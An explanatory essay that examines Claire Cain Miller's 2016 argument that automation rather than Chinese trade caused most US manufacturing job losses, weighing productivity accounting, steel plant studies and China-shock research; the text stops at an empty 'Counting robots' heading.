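# Claire Cain Miller's argument that automation, not China, is the long-term jobs killer

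## What the December 2016 article claimed

The New York Times published Claire Cain Miller's article "The Long-Term Jobs Killer Is Not China. It's Automation." on 21 December 2016, six weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Miller argued that automation (the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers used to do) had eliminated far more American jobs over the long run than trade with China had. The distinction matters for policy because a tariff may keep out imported goods but does not stop an American factory owner from buying a robot.

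Miller joined the Times in 2008 and covered the technology industry before she began writing about gender, families and the future of work, according to a biography from the publisher Key Step Media. She writes for the Upshot, the paper's section that analyzes policy and economics. The Las Vegas Sun (2016) reprinted her article, with light cuts, three days after it first ran.

### Trump's promise and the job figures

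Trump had campaigned on a different explanation for job losses. In June 2016, outside an aluminum-recycling plant in western Pennsylvania, he mainly blamed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico, and China's entry into the World Trade Organization. He called the result a "politician-made disaster" (Fortune, *Read the Full Transcript of Donald Trump's Jobs Speech*, 2016). He promised to renegotiate NAFTA or leave it, to bring trade cases against China and, if those failed, to use tariffs. *Donald Trump's Contract with the American Voter* (2016), his October plan for the first 100 days, added tariffs to discourage companies from laying off workers, moving abroad and shipping their products back. It also proposed visa rules that would offer open jobs to American workers first. Eight days before the vote, he told a crowd in Michigan, "I am going to bring back your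 jobs" (*Remarks at Macomb Community College South Campus in Warren, Michigan*, 2016).

Houseman (2018) traces the loss of factory jobs in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*. Factory jobs peaked at over 19 million in 1979. The country lost 1.4 million of them in the 1980s, mostly in metals, textiles and clothing, and the number then held roughly steady through the 1990s. It fell by 3.4 million, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007. Factories had often cut jobs in recessions, but this was the first time that most of those jobs did not come back in the recovery. By 2016 the loss since 2000 had reached nearly 5 million.

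Those figures describe the level of manufacturing employment, meaning the number of factory jobs. Manufacturing's share of all jobs has a different history. Houseman puts it at 35 percent of private employment in 1953 and just under 10 percent in 2016, with declines in both good decades and bad. The share can fall even when nobody loses a job. If factories employ 17 million people throughout while private employment grows from 50 million to 100 million, the factory share drops from 34 percent to 17 percent. Why manufacturing's share shrank for sixty years is therefore a separate question from why millions of factory jobs vanished after 2000, and a good answer to one may not explain the other well.

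Much of the argument also depends on the difference between automation and labor productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. Automation usually raises labor productivity, but so do other things. Suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each, one making 1,000 units a year and the other 500. If cheap imports close the weaker plant, average output per worker rises by a third, from 7.5 units to 10, even though neither plant automated and the 100 jobs were lost to foreign competition. Using temporary workers can have a similar effect. Houseman reports that in the 1990s manufacturers took on an estimated one million more workers from temporary-help agencies, whom official statistics count in the service sector. A factory that replaces its own employees with agency workers can show more output per employee even if the same number of people work there.

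### The case for automation

Miller's article opens with Sherry Johnson, 56, of Jefferson City, Tennessee. Johnson first lost a job to automation at a newspaper in Georgia, where she loaded paper into the presses and laid out pages. Machines later took over her work in a factory, in inventory and in filing. The article later describes Robert Stilwell, 35, who said a machine overtook his factory job and who became a convenience store cashier for much lower pay. It also describes Dennis Kriebel, 55, who lost a supervisor's job at an aluminum plant to a robot and had scraped by on odd jobs for about five years. These are the workers' own accounts of why they lost their jobs, and they make clear what displacement does to a person but can't show how common it was. Johnson's filing work wasn't factory work, so from the start "jobs" in the article covers more than manufacturing.

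Miller quotes Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who studies labor and technological change, on the scale of the effect. "Clearly automation's been much more important — it's not even close," Katz told her, speaking of "the long haul". This is the article's main claim, and at this point Miller supports it with Katz's opinion but no study. Katz was the Labor Department's chief economist under Bill Clinton, so his opinion deserves some weight. But Miller gives no dates or count, and a reader cannot tell whether he meant the number of factory jobs, their share, or jobs of every kind.

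Miller thought the candidates had said so little about automation because technology is harder to blame than a foreign country, there is no obvious way to stop it, and many of the companies behind it are American. Trump had just told a group of technology executives, "We want you to keep going with the incredible innovation." Andrew Puzder, a fast-food executive and Trump's choice for labor secretary, had praised robots in an interview that March because they "never take a vacation" and never show up late.

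Miller wrote that globalization was "clearly" responsible for some job losses, and that trade with China in the 2000s had quickly led to a net loss of 2 to 2.4 million jobs. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) produced that estimate by comparing industries and local areas that faced more and less Chinese competition. The range covers 1999 to 2011 and the whole economy, not just manufacturing. In the lower estimate, which the economists considered conservative, 985,000 of the 1.98 million lost jobs were in manufacturing. By their count, manufacturing lost about 5.8 million jobs over those years, so Chinese imports would explain roughly a sixth of the factory losses. Miller also cited work by David Autor of MIT, who co-wrote the paper, showing that people in the places most exposed to imports generally had more unemployment,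 and lower incomes for the rest of their lives.

The article's boldest claim came from Autor, who told Miller in an interview that over time automation had had a far bigger effect than globalization, and would eventually have eliminated the jobs lost to China anyway. The "anyway" appears in Miller's paraphrase, and Autor's quoted words are milder. "Some of it is globalization", he said, but to a large extent "we require many fewer workers to do the same amount of work". Autor had produced much of the evidence on China, so his concession to automation is more persuasive than it would be from someone who had always doubted the trade explanation. But nobody had measured whether automation would have eliminated those jobs without Chinese competition, and "eventually" gives no date. A 45-year-old whose plant closes in 2003 is in a very different position from one whose plant would have reduced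 its workforce through retirements until 2025, even if both plants end up with the same number of workers.

Miller's next example, from that month's news, was Carrier, a furnace maker that had planned to move work from Indianapolis to Mexico. Reuters (2016) reported that after Trump intervened, Indiana offered $7 million in tax breaks and the company agreed to keep at least 1,069 jobs in the city, though an estimated 1,300 would still go. Carrier's parent, United Technologies, also promised to invest $16 million. Its chief executive, Greg Hayes, told CNBC that the money would increase automation and that "what that ultimately means is there will be fewer jobs" (Associated Press, *CEO*, 2016).

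The Carrier story fits Miller's argument, since a politician won on trade and workers lost jobs anyway. It also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of trade and automation. Carrier had wanted to move because Mexican labor was cheaper. If it automated in Indianapolis partly to make up for that difference in wages, then foreign competition was one reason for the automation, and it isn't obvious which cause the lost jobs should be attributed to.

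### The steel and Ball State studies

Steel was the only industry for which Miller cited a study spanning decades. Allan Collard-Wexler of Duke and Jan De Loecker of Princeton examined American steel plants over some 40 years. According to their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The productivity impact of new technology*, the industry shed about 400,000 workers, 75 percent of its workforce, between 1962 and 2005, while shipments in 2005 were at the level of the early 1960s. Miller attributed this to the minimill, a smaller kind of plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace instead of making iron from ore. She added that the effect remained after the economists accounted for trade, management practices, unionization and job losses in the Midwest.

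This is good evidence that technology can eliminate most of an industry's jobs without reducing its output. But Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attributed almost half of the industry's productivity growth directly to the minimill's arrival, which leaves room for other causes. Steel was also unusual. By their figures, its employment fell 80 percent between 1972 and 2002, compared with 5 percent for the average manufacturing sector.

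For manufacturing as a whole, Miller cited an analysis from Ball State University in Indiana. She wrote that it attributed roughly 13 percent of the job losses to trade and the rest to "enhanced productivity because of automation". *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015), the source of those figures, attributed 13.4 percent of the 5.6 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to trade and 87.8 percent to productivity. Growing demand at home offset a small part of the losses. The shares varied a lot between industries, with trade accounting for 44.6 percent of the losses in apparel and leather goods but under 1 percent in machinery.

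Miller claimed more than the calculation showed when she wrote "because of automation". Hicks and Devaraj measured output per worker. They named automation and information technology as the chief causes of its rise, among "a variety of factors", but did not estimate how much each contributed. Other writers overstated the result further. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, presented it as a finding that robots took 88 percent of the lost jobs.

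A second problem is that the calculation covers 2000 to 2010, nearly the same period as the China estimate and about the worst decade for showing what happened over the long run. On trade, the two studies are closer than they look in the article. Hicks and Devaraj's 13.4 percent comes to about 750,000 factory jobs, not very far from the 985,000 that Acemoglu and colleagues found. But Miller's evidence for the headline claim, that automation dominated across manufacturing over many decades, was a study of one industry and the opinions of two eminent economists.

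### Remedies, and a warning about office work

Miller accepted that automation had generally gone well in the past, because it created new jobs as it displaced old ones, but she worried that this time could be different. Even as the economy improved after the recession, jobs and wages had not recovered for many people, particularly men without college degrees who did manual labor. She attributed the worry to "some experts" and offered no study comparing this wave of technology with earlier ones. She did cite a 2016 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for the narrower point that the first generation of displaced workers suffers because they usually lack the skills for the new, more complex tasks. In the paper's theoretical model, as The Journalist's Resource describes it, inequality rises during the transition, but forces within the economy limit the increase in the long run. This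 result is at least as consistent with automation's past record as with a break from it.

In the article, labor economists recommended retraining workers and helping more of the next generation earn college degrees. They also wanted to raise the minimum wage, strengthen unions, create more jobs in the public sector and expand the earned-income tax credit, a tax refund that tops up low wages. Miller wrote that few of these were policies Trump had said he would pursue. That seems fair, although his October plan did promise more vocational education and cheaper college. Katz warned that letting companies automate with no support for workers was "a recipe for blaming immigrants and trade and other things".

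The outgoing Obama administration had put forward a similar program the day before. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016) called for high-quality early education, training and guidance for people changing jobs, and a stronger safety net. The proposals included wage insurance, which pays a displaced worker part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. The administration was more cautious than Katz about causes. In announcing the report, the White House (2016) said that the effects of automation driven by artificial intelligence "may be difficult to separate" from those of globalization, weaker bargaining power and past policy, and that workers would need help whether or not anyone could determine how much each factor contributed.

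Miller ended by writing that computers were also learning white-collar and service work, and that existing technology could automate 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do. The figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose researchers wrote in McKinsey Quarterly's *Where machines could replace humans* that they had rated how technically feasible it was to automate more than 2,000 work activities. It is a percentage of activities rather than jobs, and they did not offer it as a forecast. They expected automation to eliminate very few occupations entirely within a decade, because cost, wages, regulation and public acceptance also affect whether a company automates. In one of their examples, supermarkets adopted bar-code scanners on a large scale in the 1980s, but the number of cashiers still grew by more than 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2013.

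The researchers rated office work as quite exposed to automation. Collecting and processing data took up a third of all working time in the United States, and they judged more than 60 percent of it automatable with 2016 technology. The share was 9 percent for managing people and 18 percent for planning, decisions and creative work, which included writing software and promotional copy. Miller listed creativity, managing people and caregiving as the safest work. Johnson, the worker from her opening, had done caregiving work at an animal shelter, which was her favorite job and, at $8.65 an hour, the best paid she had ever had.

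## What productivity figures show about lost jobs

Miller's two main pieces of evidence about factories, the steel study and the Ball State analysis, both rely on productivity measures. These measures are a fairly good guide to why steel jobs disappeared but a much poorer one for manufacturing as a whole, because output per worker can rise for different reasons in different industries.

### Steel

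A traditional steelworks, which economists call vertically integrated, makes iron from ore, coke and limestone in a blast furnace and turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap, so it needs no blast furnace and can run efficiently at a much smaller size. At first, minimills mostly made lower-quality products, such as the bars that reinforce concrete, and they began making some kinds of sheet steel only in the mid-1980s.

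Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used census records of individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002 to measure the effect of the new technology. They had two advantages that researchers often lack: they knew which technology each plant used, and the products had barely changed in 40 years. Output can therefore be counted in tons, and higher output per worker reflected better production methods rather than better steel. The industry made 130 million tons with 500,000 workers in 1960 and 110 million tons with 100,000 workers in 2000, so output per worker rose from 260 tons to 1,100.

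To isolate the minimill's effect, the economists estimated each plant's total factor productivity, meaning the output that its quantities of labor, capital and materials do not account for. Minimills were 7.5 percent more productive on average. This gap could have arisen because better companies built minimills, or because companies built them in states with weak unions, so the economists also made narrower comparisons. The advantage was 8.4 percent among plants that belonged to the same company in the same year, 10.2 percent among plants in the same state and year, and 18 percent among plants that shared both a company and a state. Imports were harder to rule out. Foreign competition grew more slowly in steel than in most of manufacturing, and judging by the pattern across industries, it could explain at most a third of steel's productivity growth.

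Minimills also raised the average productivity of the older integrated mills. They took over the market for bars, and many of the integrated mills that specialized in bars closed. The survivors mostly made sheet steel and were more productive. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attributed 81 percent of the industry's productivity growth to the new technology, counting both these closures and the minimills' own gains.

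That is a share of productivity growth, though, and they did not calculate a matching share of the 400,000 lost jobs. The dollar value of shipments also fell by more than half in the decade after the early 1970s before it recovered, so a slump in sales must have cost some steelworkers their jobs. Still, technology remains the natural explanation for most of the losses, and the plant records support it.

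Steel's productivity growth was as unusual as its job losses. Between 1972 and 2002, total factor productivity rose 28 percent in steel and 3 percent in the median manufacturing industry. Steel's job losses also came too early to explain the collapse in factory employment after 2000. Only about 100,000 steelworkers were left by then, and even if all of them had lost their jobs, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the factory jobs lost over the next decade.

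### The Ball State calculation

Hicks and Devaraj covered every manufacturing industry, using national totals instead of plant records. They first estimated how many workers it would have taken to make 2010's output at 2000's output per worker. They give 20.9 million in their text and 20.27 million in their table. The table's figure is probably right, since it matches the 67.5 percent rise in output per worker that they report elsewhere. Factories employed 12.1 million people in 2010, so the table lists the difference, 8.2 million jobs, as "not filled" because of productivity.

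The figure of 8.2 million jobs is higher than the 5.6 million that factories actually lost, because real output (the value of production after removing price changes, with better quality counted as more output) rose by about 14 percent on these figures. Without any productivity growth, employment would have had to rise from about 17.8 million to 20.3 million to produce that much. Hicks and Devaraj offered the 8.2 million figure as an illustration and warned that "this isn't actually the lost jobs to productivity". Without the productivity gains, goods would have cost more and people would have bought fewer of them, so many of those jobs would never have existed.

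The better-known 87.8 percent comes from a separate accounting decomposition, which splits a change in jobs into labelled parts without showing what caused the change. In this calculation, jobs increase when Americans buy more manufactured goods or exports grow, and decrease when imports grow or each worker produces more. Productivity accounts for 87.8 percent of the job loss, or roughly 4.96 million jobs, and trade for 13.4 percent, or about 750,000. Growing demand at home added back about 70,000 jobs, or 1.2 percent.

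Hicks and Devaraj knew that cheap foreign parts can make a factory look more productive, because it needs fewer workers of its own when it buys more of its product from outside. They tried to correct for this by subtracting the change in each industry's purchases of materials, but called the adjustment imperfect. It lowered the productivity figure by more than 5 percent only in textiles, apparel and computers.

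They also argued that their trade figure fits the larger, economy-wide estimates of losses from Chinese imports. Adding a standard multiplier for jobs lost at suppliers and at shops where factory workers spend their pay raised their figure to about 1.6 million. They then scaled down Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 2.4 million to fit a ten-year period, got 1.4 to 1.7 million, and called the match unusually close.

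The match is looser than that. They treated the China estimate as covering 1999 to 2013, but it ends in 2011, so they seem to have scaled it down too much. Scaling it in proportion over the right years gives about 1.7 to 2 million jobs. The two figures also measure different things, since Hicks and Devaraj counted exports minus imports with every country, while Acemoglu and colleagues counted only imports from China. Both can be right only if trade with the rest of the world had almost no net effect on jobs.

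### Faster computers and closed plants

Computers and electronics account for 3.9 million of the 8.2 million jobs "not filled", but the industry actually lost about 694,000. Houseman called the claim "absurd". She explains that statisticians adjust the industry's output for quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's faster model, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. By this method, the industry's real output grew 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016, while that of the rest of manufacturing grew 45 percent. Houseman thinks statisticians are right to make the adjustment, but it doesn't mean that a 2010 computer took less work to build than a 2000 one, and she notes that the industry had automated many years earlier. It lost jobs mainly because production moved to Asia.

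Even with computers excluded, productivity is still by far the largest item in the Ball State figures for 2000 to 2010. The other industries in the table have about 4 million jobs "not filled", and they lost nearly 5 million.

Whether the figures include the computer industry matters much more for the other question, why manufacturing's share of jobs shrank over decades. Employment in a sector grows more slowly than in the whole economy if its output grows more slowly, its labor productivity grows faster, or both. From 1977 to 2016, factory employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment as a whole. Houseman found that faster productivity growth accounted for 85 percent of this gap and slower output growth for 15 percent. Without the computer industry, the shares are 39 percent and 61 percent. The 61 percent can't simply be attributed to trade, because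 output can also grow slowly when people prefer to spend on services. But excluding computers removes the main statistical reason for thinking that productivity explains nearly all of the decline.

Houseman also objects that imports can raise average output per worker by closing the plants that need the most labor, and this applies even where quality adjustment matters little. She describes a case study of wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture, which requires skilled handwork and is hard to automate. Between 1997 and 2007, as Asian imports surged, most of the large American plants closed and employment fell by half. One big survivor had mechanized its finishing and sold furniture for customers to assemble, which moved that work out of the factory. Another turned out to import all its wooden furniture from China. Both would have high output per worker, and an accounting decomposition would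 attribute much of the change in employment to productivity.

The decomposition probably also understates the part due to trade. When a manufacturer switches from an American supplier to a cheaper Chinese one, official price indexes miss the drop in price, so they understate how fast real imports are growing.

### The starting date

In *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post that borrowed its title from the Ball State study, Campbell (2017) objected to starting the count in 2000. He calculated that factory employment would have grown 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 if productivity had not changed. Productivity grew quickly, but output grew about as fast, so the number of jobs hardly changed. An account of the later job losses therefore has to explain why output stopped keeping up with productivity after 2000, and a calculation that begins in that year can't do that.

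Campbell misread a number when he wrote that, on the Ball State figures, jobs would have fallen 12 percent after 2000 without productivity growth. The table implies a rise of 14 percent. His objection still holds, because computers account for nearly all of that growth, and the table implies a fall of roughly 5 percent in the other industries.

Newer figures show this more clearly. *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, a spring 2026 paper by Gordon and Ryu, puts labor productivity growth at 4.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2000 and 5 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. Employment was stable in the 1990s but fell 4 percent a year in the 2000s. Output growth changed far more than productivity growth, dropping from 4.7 percent a year to 1 percent. Fast productivity growth isn't enough to explain why millions of jobs vanished after 2000, since similar growth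 before then had done little harm to employment.

Gordon and Ryu blame imports for the change. Leaving out computers, they found that output grew less from 2000 to 2010 in industries where imports had gained more of the market, with a correlation of −0.69. They think productivity kept rising in that decade partly because weak plants closed. If so, trade would have caused some of the job losses that the Ball State split attributes to productivity. They had only industry totals, so they could not measure how much of the productivity growth came from closures.

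### What happened after 2010

If productivity growth destroys factory jobs, jobs should do better when it stops. Manufacturing output per hour rose 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2007 but fell 0.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2022, according to *The Mysterious Slowdown in U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2024), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. The slowdown affected both the industries that had grown fastest and the slower ones, and the largest companies as well as smaller ones.

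Factory employment recovered somewhat between 2010 and 2016, a period the Harvard economist Lawrence called the exception that proves the rule. *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth* (Lawrence, 2017) puts the gain at 1.6 million jobs. That looks too high, since the employment totals in Houseman and in Gordon and Ryu imply a gain of under a million, but employment clearly rose. The trade deficit in manufactured goods grew from $412 billion to $639 billion over the same years, so better trade performance can't be the reason.

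His rule is about how people spend money. When factories become more productive, goods get cheaper, and people buy somewhat more of them but spend most of the savings on services. Factories would need as many workers as before if people bought a lot more goods instead. From 1947 to 2016, the price of goods relative to services fell by almost 2 percent a year, but the quantity of goods Americans bought relative to services rose by less than 1 percent a year.

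This is a good explanation for manufacturing's shrinking share of jobs. The share began to fall in the 1950s, long before imports mattered much. Between 1973 and 2010 it fell by an average of 0.40 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.39 points across a group of industrial countries that included Germany and Japan, which ran large trade surpluses in manufactured goods. Lawrence also found that a straight line fitted to the American share from 1960 to 1980 and extended for 30 years almost exactly matches the share in 2010. One critic replied that a straight line would eventually take factory employment to zero. Lawrence answered that a straight line fits the data better than a curve.

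The line is less useful for explaining the lost jobs, because it is just as straight in the 1990s, when factory employment was stable, as in the 2000s, when it collapsed. Lawrence argues that the collapse was predictable from the weak growth of total employment in that decade. But this does not explain why total employment grew so slowly, and lost factory jobs may have been part of the reason.

The recovery after 2010 also supports Lawrence's theory less than it appears to. The number of jobs equals output divided by output per worker, so when output is roughly flat, jobs and productivity have to move in opposite directions, whatever the cause. But two other facts fit his theory's predictions. The price of manufactured goods stopped falling relative to other prices, and goods made up 32.9 percent of national spending in 2016, almost the same as in 2008. However, Gordon and Ryu report that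 output per hour jumped 8 percent in 2009–10 because companies had laid off more people in the recession than the drop in output required. When they rehired, jobs rose and productivity looked weak. Lawrence thought this effect should have faded by 2016.

Even if he is right about productivity, the period offers little support for equating productivity with robots. Lawrence himself concluded that fears of robots displacing large numbers of factory workers "appear misplaced" so far. The number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers rose from 176 in 2015 to 307 in 2024, but Gordon and Ryu found that robots made up only 1.1 percent of the sector's spending on equipment in 2021. Automation also includes software and ordinary machinery, so its share was certainly larger. It may have replaced many workers in particular plants, but it did not surge enough to appear in the national figures.

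### Whether better products mean less work

The slowdown may be partly a mistake in the statistics. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) compared official consumer prices with official producer and import prices, and found that they sometimes differed widely. From 1997 to 2023, the consumer price of televisions fell 15.4 percent a year after adjustment for quality, while producer and import prices for the nearest category, audio and video equipment, fell about 1.7 percent a year. They concluded that producer prices miss many improvements in quality, which makes real output look too low. They estimated that official figures understate manufacturing's total factor productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. They acknowledged that their method is indirect and that the consumer prices could be wrong instead.

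With their correction, manufacturing productivity kept growing after 2009, by 0.6 percent a year. But the correction is slightly larger for the earlier years, so Atalay and colleagues say it cannot explain the slowdown. Gordon and Ryu reached the same conclusion for labor productivity. They used these corrections for every industry except computers, where they relied on other research. Their adjustments raised growth after 2010 from −0.3 to 0.7 percent a year, but raised growth before 2010 by more, so the slowdown widened from 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

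The kind of productivity the correction adds matters more for the argument about jobs. If a factory makes the same number of televisions with the same staff, but each one has a sharper screen, its measured productivity rises even though nobody has less work to do. Counting the sharper screen is right for measuring living standards, but it doesn't show whether any labor was saved. A useful measure of that would be closer to tons of steel per worker, and productivity figures move further from such a measure as statisticians get better at capturing quality.

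Houseman points out that from 2000 to 2007 the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the auto industry's real output rose by about 3.5 percent a year. Better cars account for part of the difference, and the offshoring of parts production and assembly may account for some of the rest. Hicks and Devaraj list 586,000 jobs in the industry as "not filled" because of productivity, equal to 93 percent of its losses from 2000 to 2010. If they had measured output by the number of vehicles, they would have attributed much of that loss to lower production. Houseman accepts that automation may well have eliminated auto jobs, but this calculation can't show how many.

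## What comparisons of industries and regions show

Economists have tried to separate the effects of Chinese imports and new machines on factory jobs by comparing regions or industries that faced more of one or the other. National productivity figures can't show how many jobs would have survived without the imports or the machines, because the whole country got both at about the same time.

### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

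American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Economists call this surge and its effects the China shock. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, measured what it did to 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Nobody records which town's workers an imported chair competes with, so they assigned imports to places according to who made the same goods:

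$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_j} \cdot \frac{\Delta M_j}{L_i}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of workers in industry $j$ in zone $i$, $L_j$ is the industry's national workforce, $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in imports of its products from China, and $L_i$ is the zone's total workforce.

Suppose furniture imports grow by $2 billion and machinery imports by $400 million in a country with 100,000 furniture workers and 200,000 machinery workers. Zone A has 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 make furniture and 1,000 make machinery. It has 1 percent of the country's furniture workers, so its share of the increase in furniture imports is $20 million. It has 0.5 percent of the machinery workers, so its share of the increase in machinery imports is $2 million. Its exposure is therefore $22 million divided by 10,000 workers, or $2,200 per worker. Zone B also has 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them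 in factories, but they all make machinery, so its exposure is only $400 per worker. The actual differences in exposure between zones also came mostly from what local factories made, while the size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation.

Imports can be a misleading measure of the harm from Chinese competition. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports and American furniture jobs may both rise, making the imports look harmless. Autor and his co-authors therefore predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales jump there too, the cause is probably in China rather than in American demand. This technique, called an instrumental variable, uses an outside source of variation to isolate one cause. With it, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker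 lowers the share of working-age people in factory jobs by 0.60 percentage points over a decade, compared with 0.17 without it.

Autor and colleagues could not rule out that automation was the underlying cause of the imports, a weakness of their method that bears directly on Miller's argument. Automation could have weakened the same labor-intensive industries in every rich country, opening all of these markets to Chinese goods. The researchers thought this unlikely to be the main explanation because China's own manufacturing was changing so fast, with total factor productivity growing about 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, roughly twice the American rate.

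### From exposure to lost factory jobs

The 0.60 figure, applied to the actual growth in imports, would explain 44 percent of the fall in the share of working-age people in factory jobs between 1990 and 2007. But some of those imports reflected American demand, so Autor and colleagues counted only the 48 percent of the variation in exposure that they attributed to China's rise. That lowers the estimate to 21 percent for the whole period and 26 percent, or 982,000 jobs, for 2000 to 2007. The "one-quarter" in their abstract, which became the standard summary, is closer to the second figure.

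Places that made furniture and toys might have been losing factory jobs anyway, so the economists looked at the 1970s and 1980s, before Chinese imports mattered much. Zones that would later face more imports did relatively well in the 1970s and slightly worse in the 1980s, though the 1980s difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, found that checks of this kind can mislead when researchers adjust for local conditions measured too late. For example, two zones might both have had 20 percent of their jobs in manufacturing in 1990, one down from 26 percent and the other from 22. Matching on the 1990 share pairs a zone that had an unusually bad run with one that didn't, which can hide the difference in their underlying trends. When Arora adjusted for conditions in 1975, the zones that later faced more imports had been doing better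 than others in all six of the ten-year periods before 1990. When he adjusted for 1990 conditions, they had no such advantage in the most recent period.

Using the earlier date raises the estimated loss from 0.27 to 0.36 factory jobs per 100 working-age residents for each $1,000 of imports. (Arora used different data and methods, so neither figure is comparable with the original 0.60.) The earlier date also makes the estimate less certain. If, even without Chinese imports, the exposed zones could have diverged from the others after 1990 by as much as they did in the most extreme earlier period, the data are consistent with no effect, whichever date one uses. Chinese imports eliminated more jobs than the usual estimates imply if the exposed zones' earlier advantage would otherwise have continued, but some of those jobs would have disappeared anyway if that advantage was about to reverse.

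### How the estimate reached 2 million

The range of 2 to 2.4 million jobs that Miller cited comes from two calculations. For the lower figure, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 392 manufacturing industries. Those that faced more Chinese imports lost more jobs, and this direct effect amounted to a loss of 560,000 factory jobs between 1999 and 2011.

The economists then added the effect on suppliers. Iron-ore mines, for example, sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, so they lose business when steel mills and their customers do. Including suppliers raises the estimate of factory jobs lost to 985,000 and of all jobs lost to 1.98 million. The total fell to 1.27 million, including 597,000 in manufacturing, when the economists allowed each of ten broad groups of manufacturing industries to have its own trend, so that industries were compared with others in the same group.

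The higher figure, 2.37 million, comes from comparing commuting zones, which captures two local effects that comparing industries misses. People who lose factory jobs may find work with other local employers, which would reduce total job losses, but they also have less to spend in local shops and restaurants, which would increase them. Acemoglu and colleagues found almost no net change in employment in the industries that didn't compete with China, and concluded that the drop in spending had cancelled out any new hiring.

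That estimate is very imprecise, as the published standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.2 to 4.5 million jobs. The similarity between 1.98 and 2.37 million is therefore less reassuring than it seems, especially because the industry calculation leaves out re-employment and local spending, while the regional one leaves out suppliers in other parts of the country.

### A trade law that changed no tariffs

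Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, studied the same period without relying on Chinese exports to other countries. Since 1980, Chinese goods had entered the United States at the low tariffs that most trading partners paid, but the president had to renew this treatment every year. Congress could have ended it, and the House voted to do so in 1990, 1991 and 1992. Without renewal, the average tariff would have risen from 4 percent to 37 percent. A law passed in October 2000 made the low rates permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization.

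No tariff fell, but moving production to China became much less risky. The toy maker Mattel had told Congress that losing the low rates would be catastrophic, because toys would face a 70 percent duty. The threatened increase varied between industries, mostly because of a 1930 tariff law, so Congress could not have set the rates in response to job losses in the 1990s.

Industries where the threat of higher tariffs had been larger lost more jobs after 2000. An industry at the 75th percentile of the tariff gap had an additional employment loss of about 8 percent compared with one at the 25th. Pierce and Schott found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of permanent low tariffs in 1980. This makes it harder to argue that automation was the real cause, because automation would have had to speed up around 2001 in the industries with high 1930 tariffs, in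 America but not in Europe.

Trade also led surviving American plants in the affected industries to use more capital per worker. Some probably switched to products that needed less labor, while others may have bought labor-saving machines. Pierce and Schott could not determine how much each change contributed, but a plant that automates to survive Chinese competition loses jobs to both trade and automation, as may have happened at Carrier.

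### Computers and imports side by side

In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of trade and computers on the same commuting zones. They used job descriptions to identify the occupations with the most routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production work, which are the easiest to computerize. They measured a zone's exposure to automation by the share of its workers in those occupations.

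The measure of routine work had almost no correlation with exposure to Chinese imports when zones were weighted by population. Import competition was concentrated in places that made furniture, toys, clothing and shoes, many of them in states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Routine work was common in factory towns around the Great Lakes, but also in New York, Chicago and Dallas, which had many office clerks. This lack of overlap makes it easier to separate the effects of automation from those of import competition.

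Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with any job by 0.83 percentage points over a decade. Areas with more routine work lost production and clerical jobs but gained others. Autor and colleagues' estimates imply that the share of people with jobs fell about 0.8 points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of routine work than in one at the 25th. The same comparison for imports gives a similar drop of 0.9 points, but the estimate for routine work is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

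The earlier *China Syndrome* study has a result more favorable to Miller for factory jobs alone. It controlled for routine work, and each additional percentage point of routine employment went with a 0.25-point larger fall in the share of people in factory jobs. The same comparison of zones gives a loss of about 0.9 points a decade from routine work and roughly 0.7 from imports. This is only weak evidence about causes, because the economists weren't trying to estimate the effect of automation there. But it is what one would expect if computers eliminated many factory jobs while other local employers made up for most of the loss.

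Imports and computers also affected manufacturing at different times. The effect of imports grew after 2000 as imports accelerated. The effect of computers on the mix of factory jobs was largest in the 1980s and smallest in the 2000s, when their effect outside manufacturing was growing. The timing of computers' effect therefore fits the long decline in manufacturing better than the sudden collapse after 2000, although a study that begins in 1980 can't explain why manufacturing's share of jobs had been falling since the 1950s.

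### Counting robots

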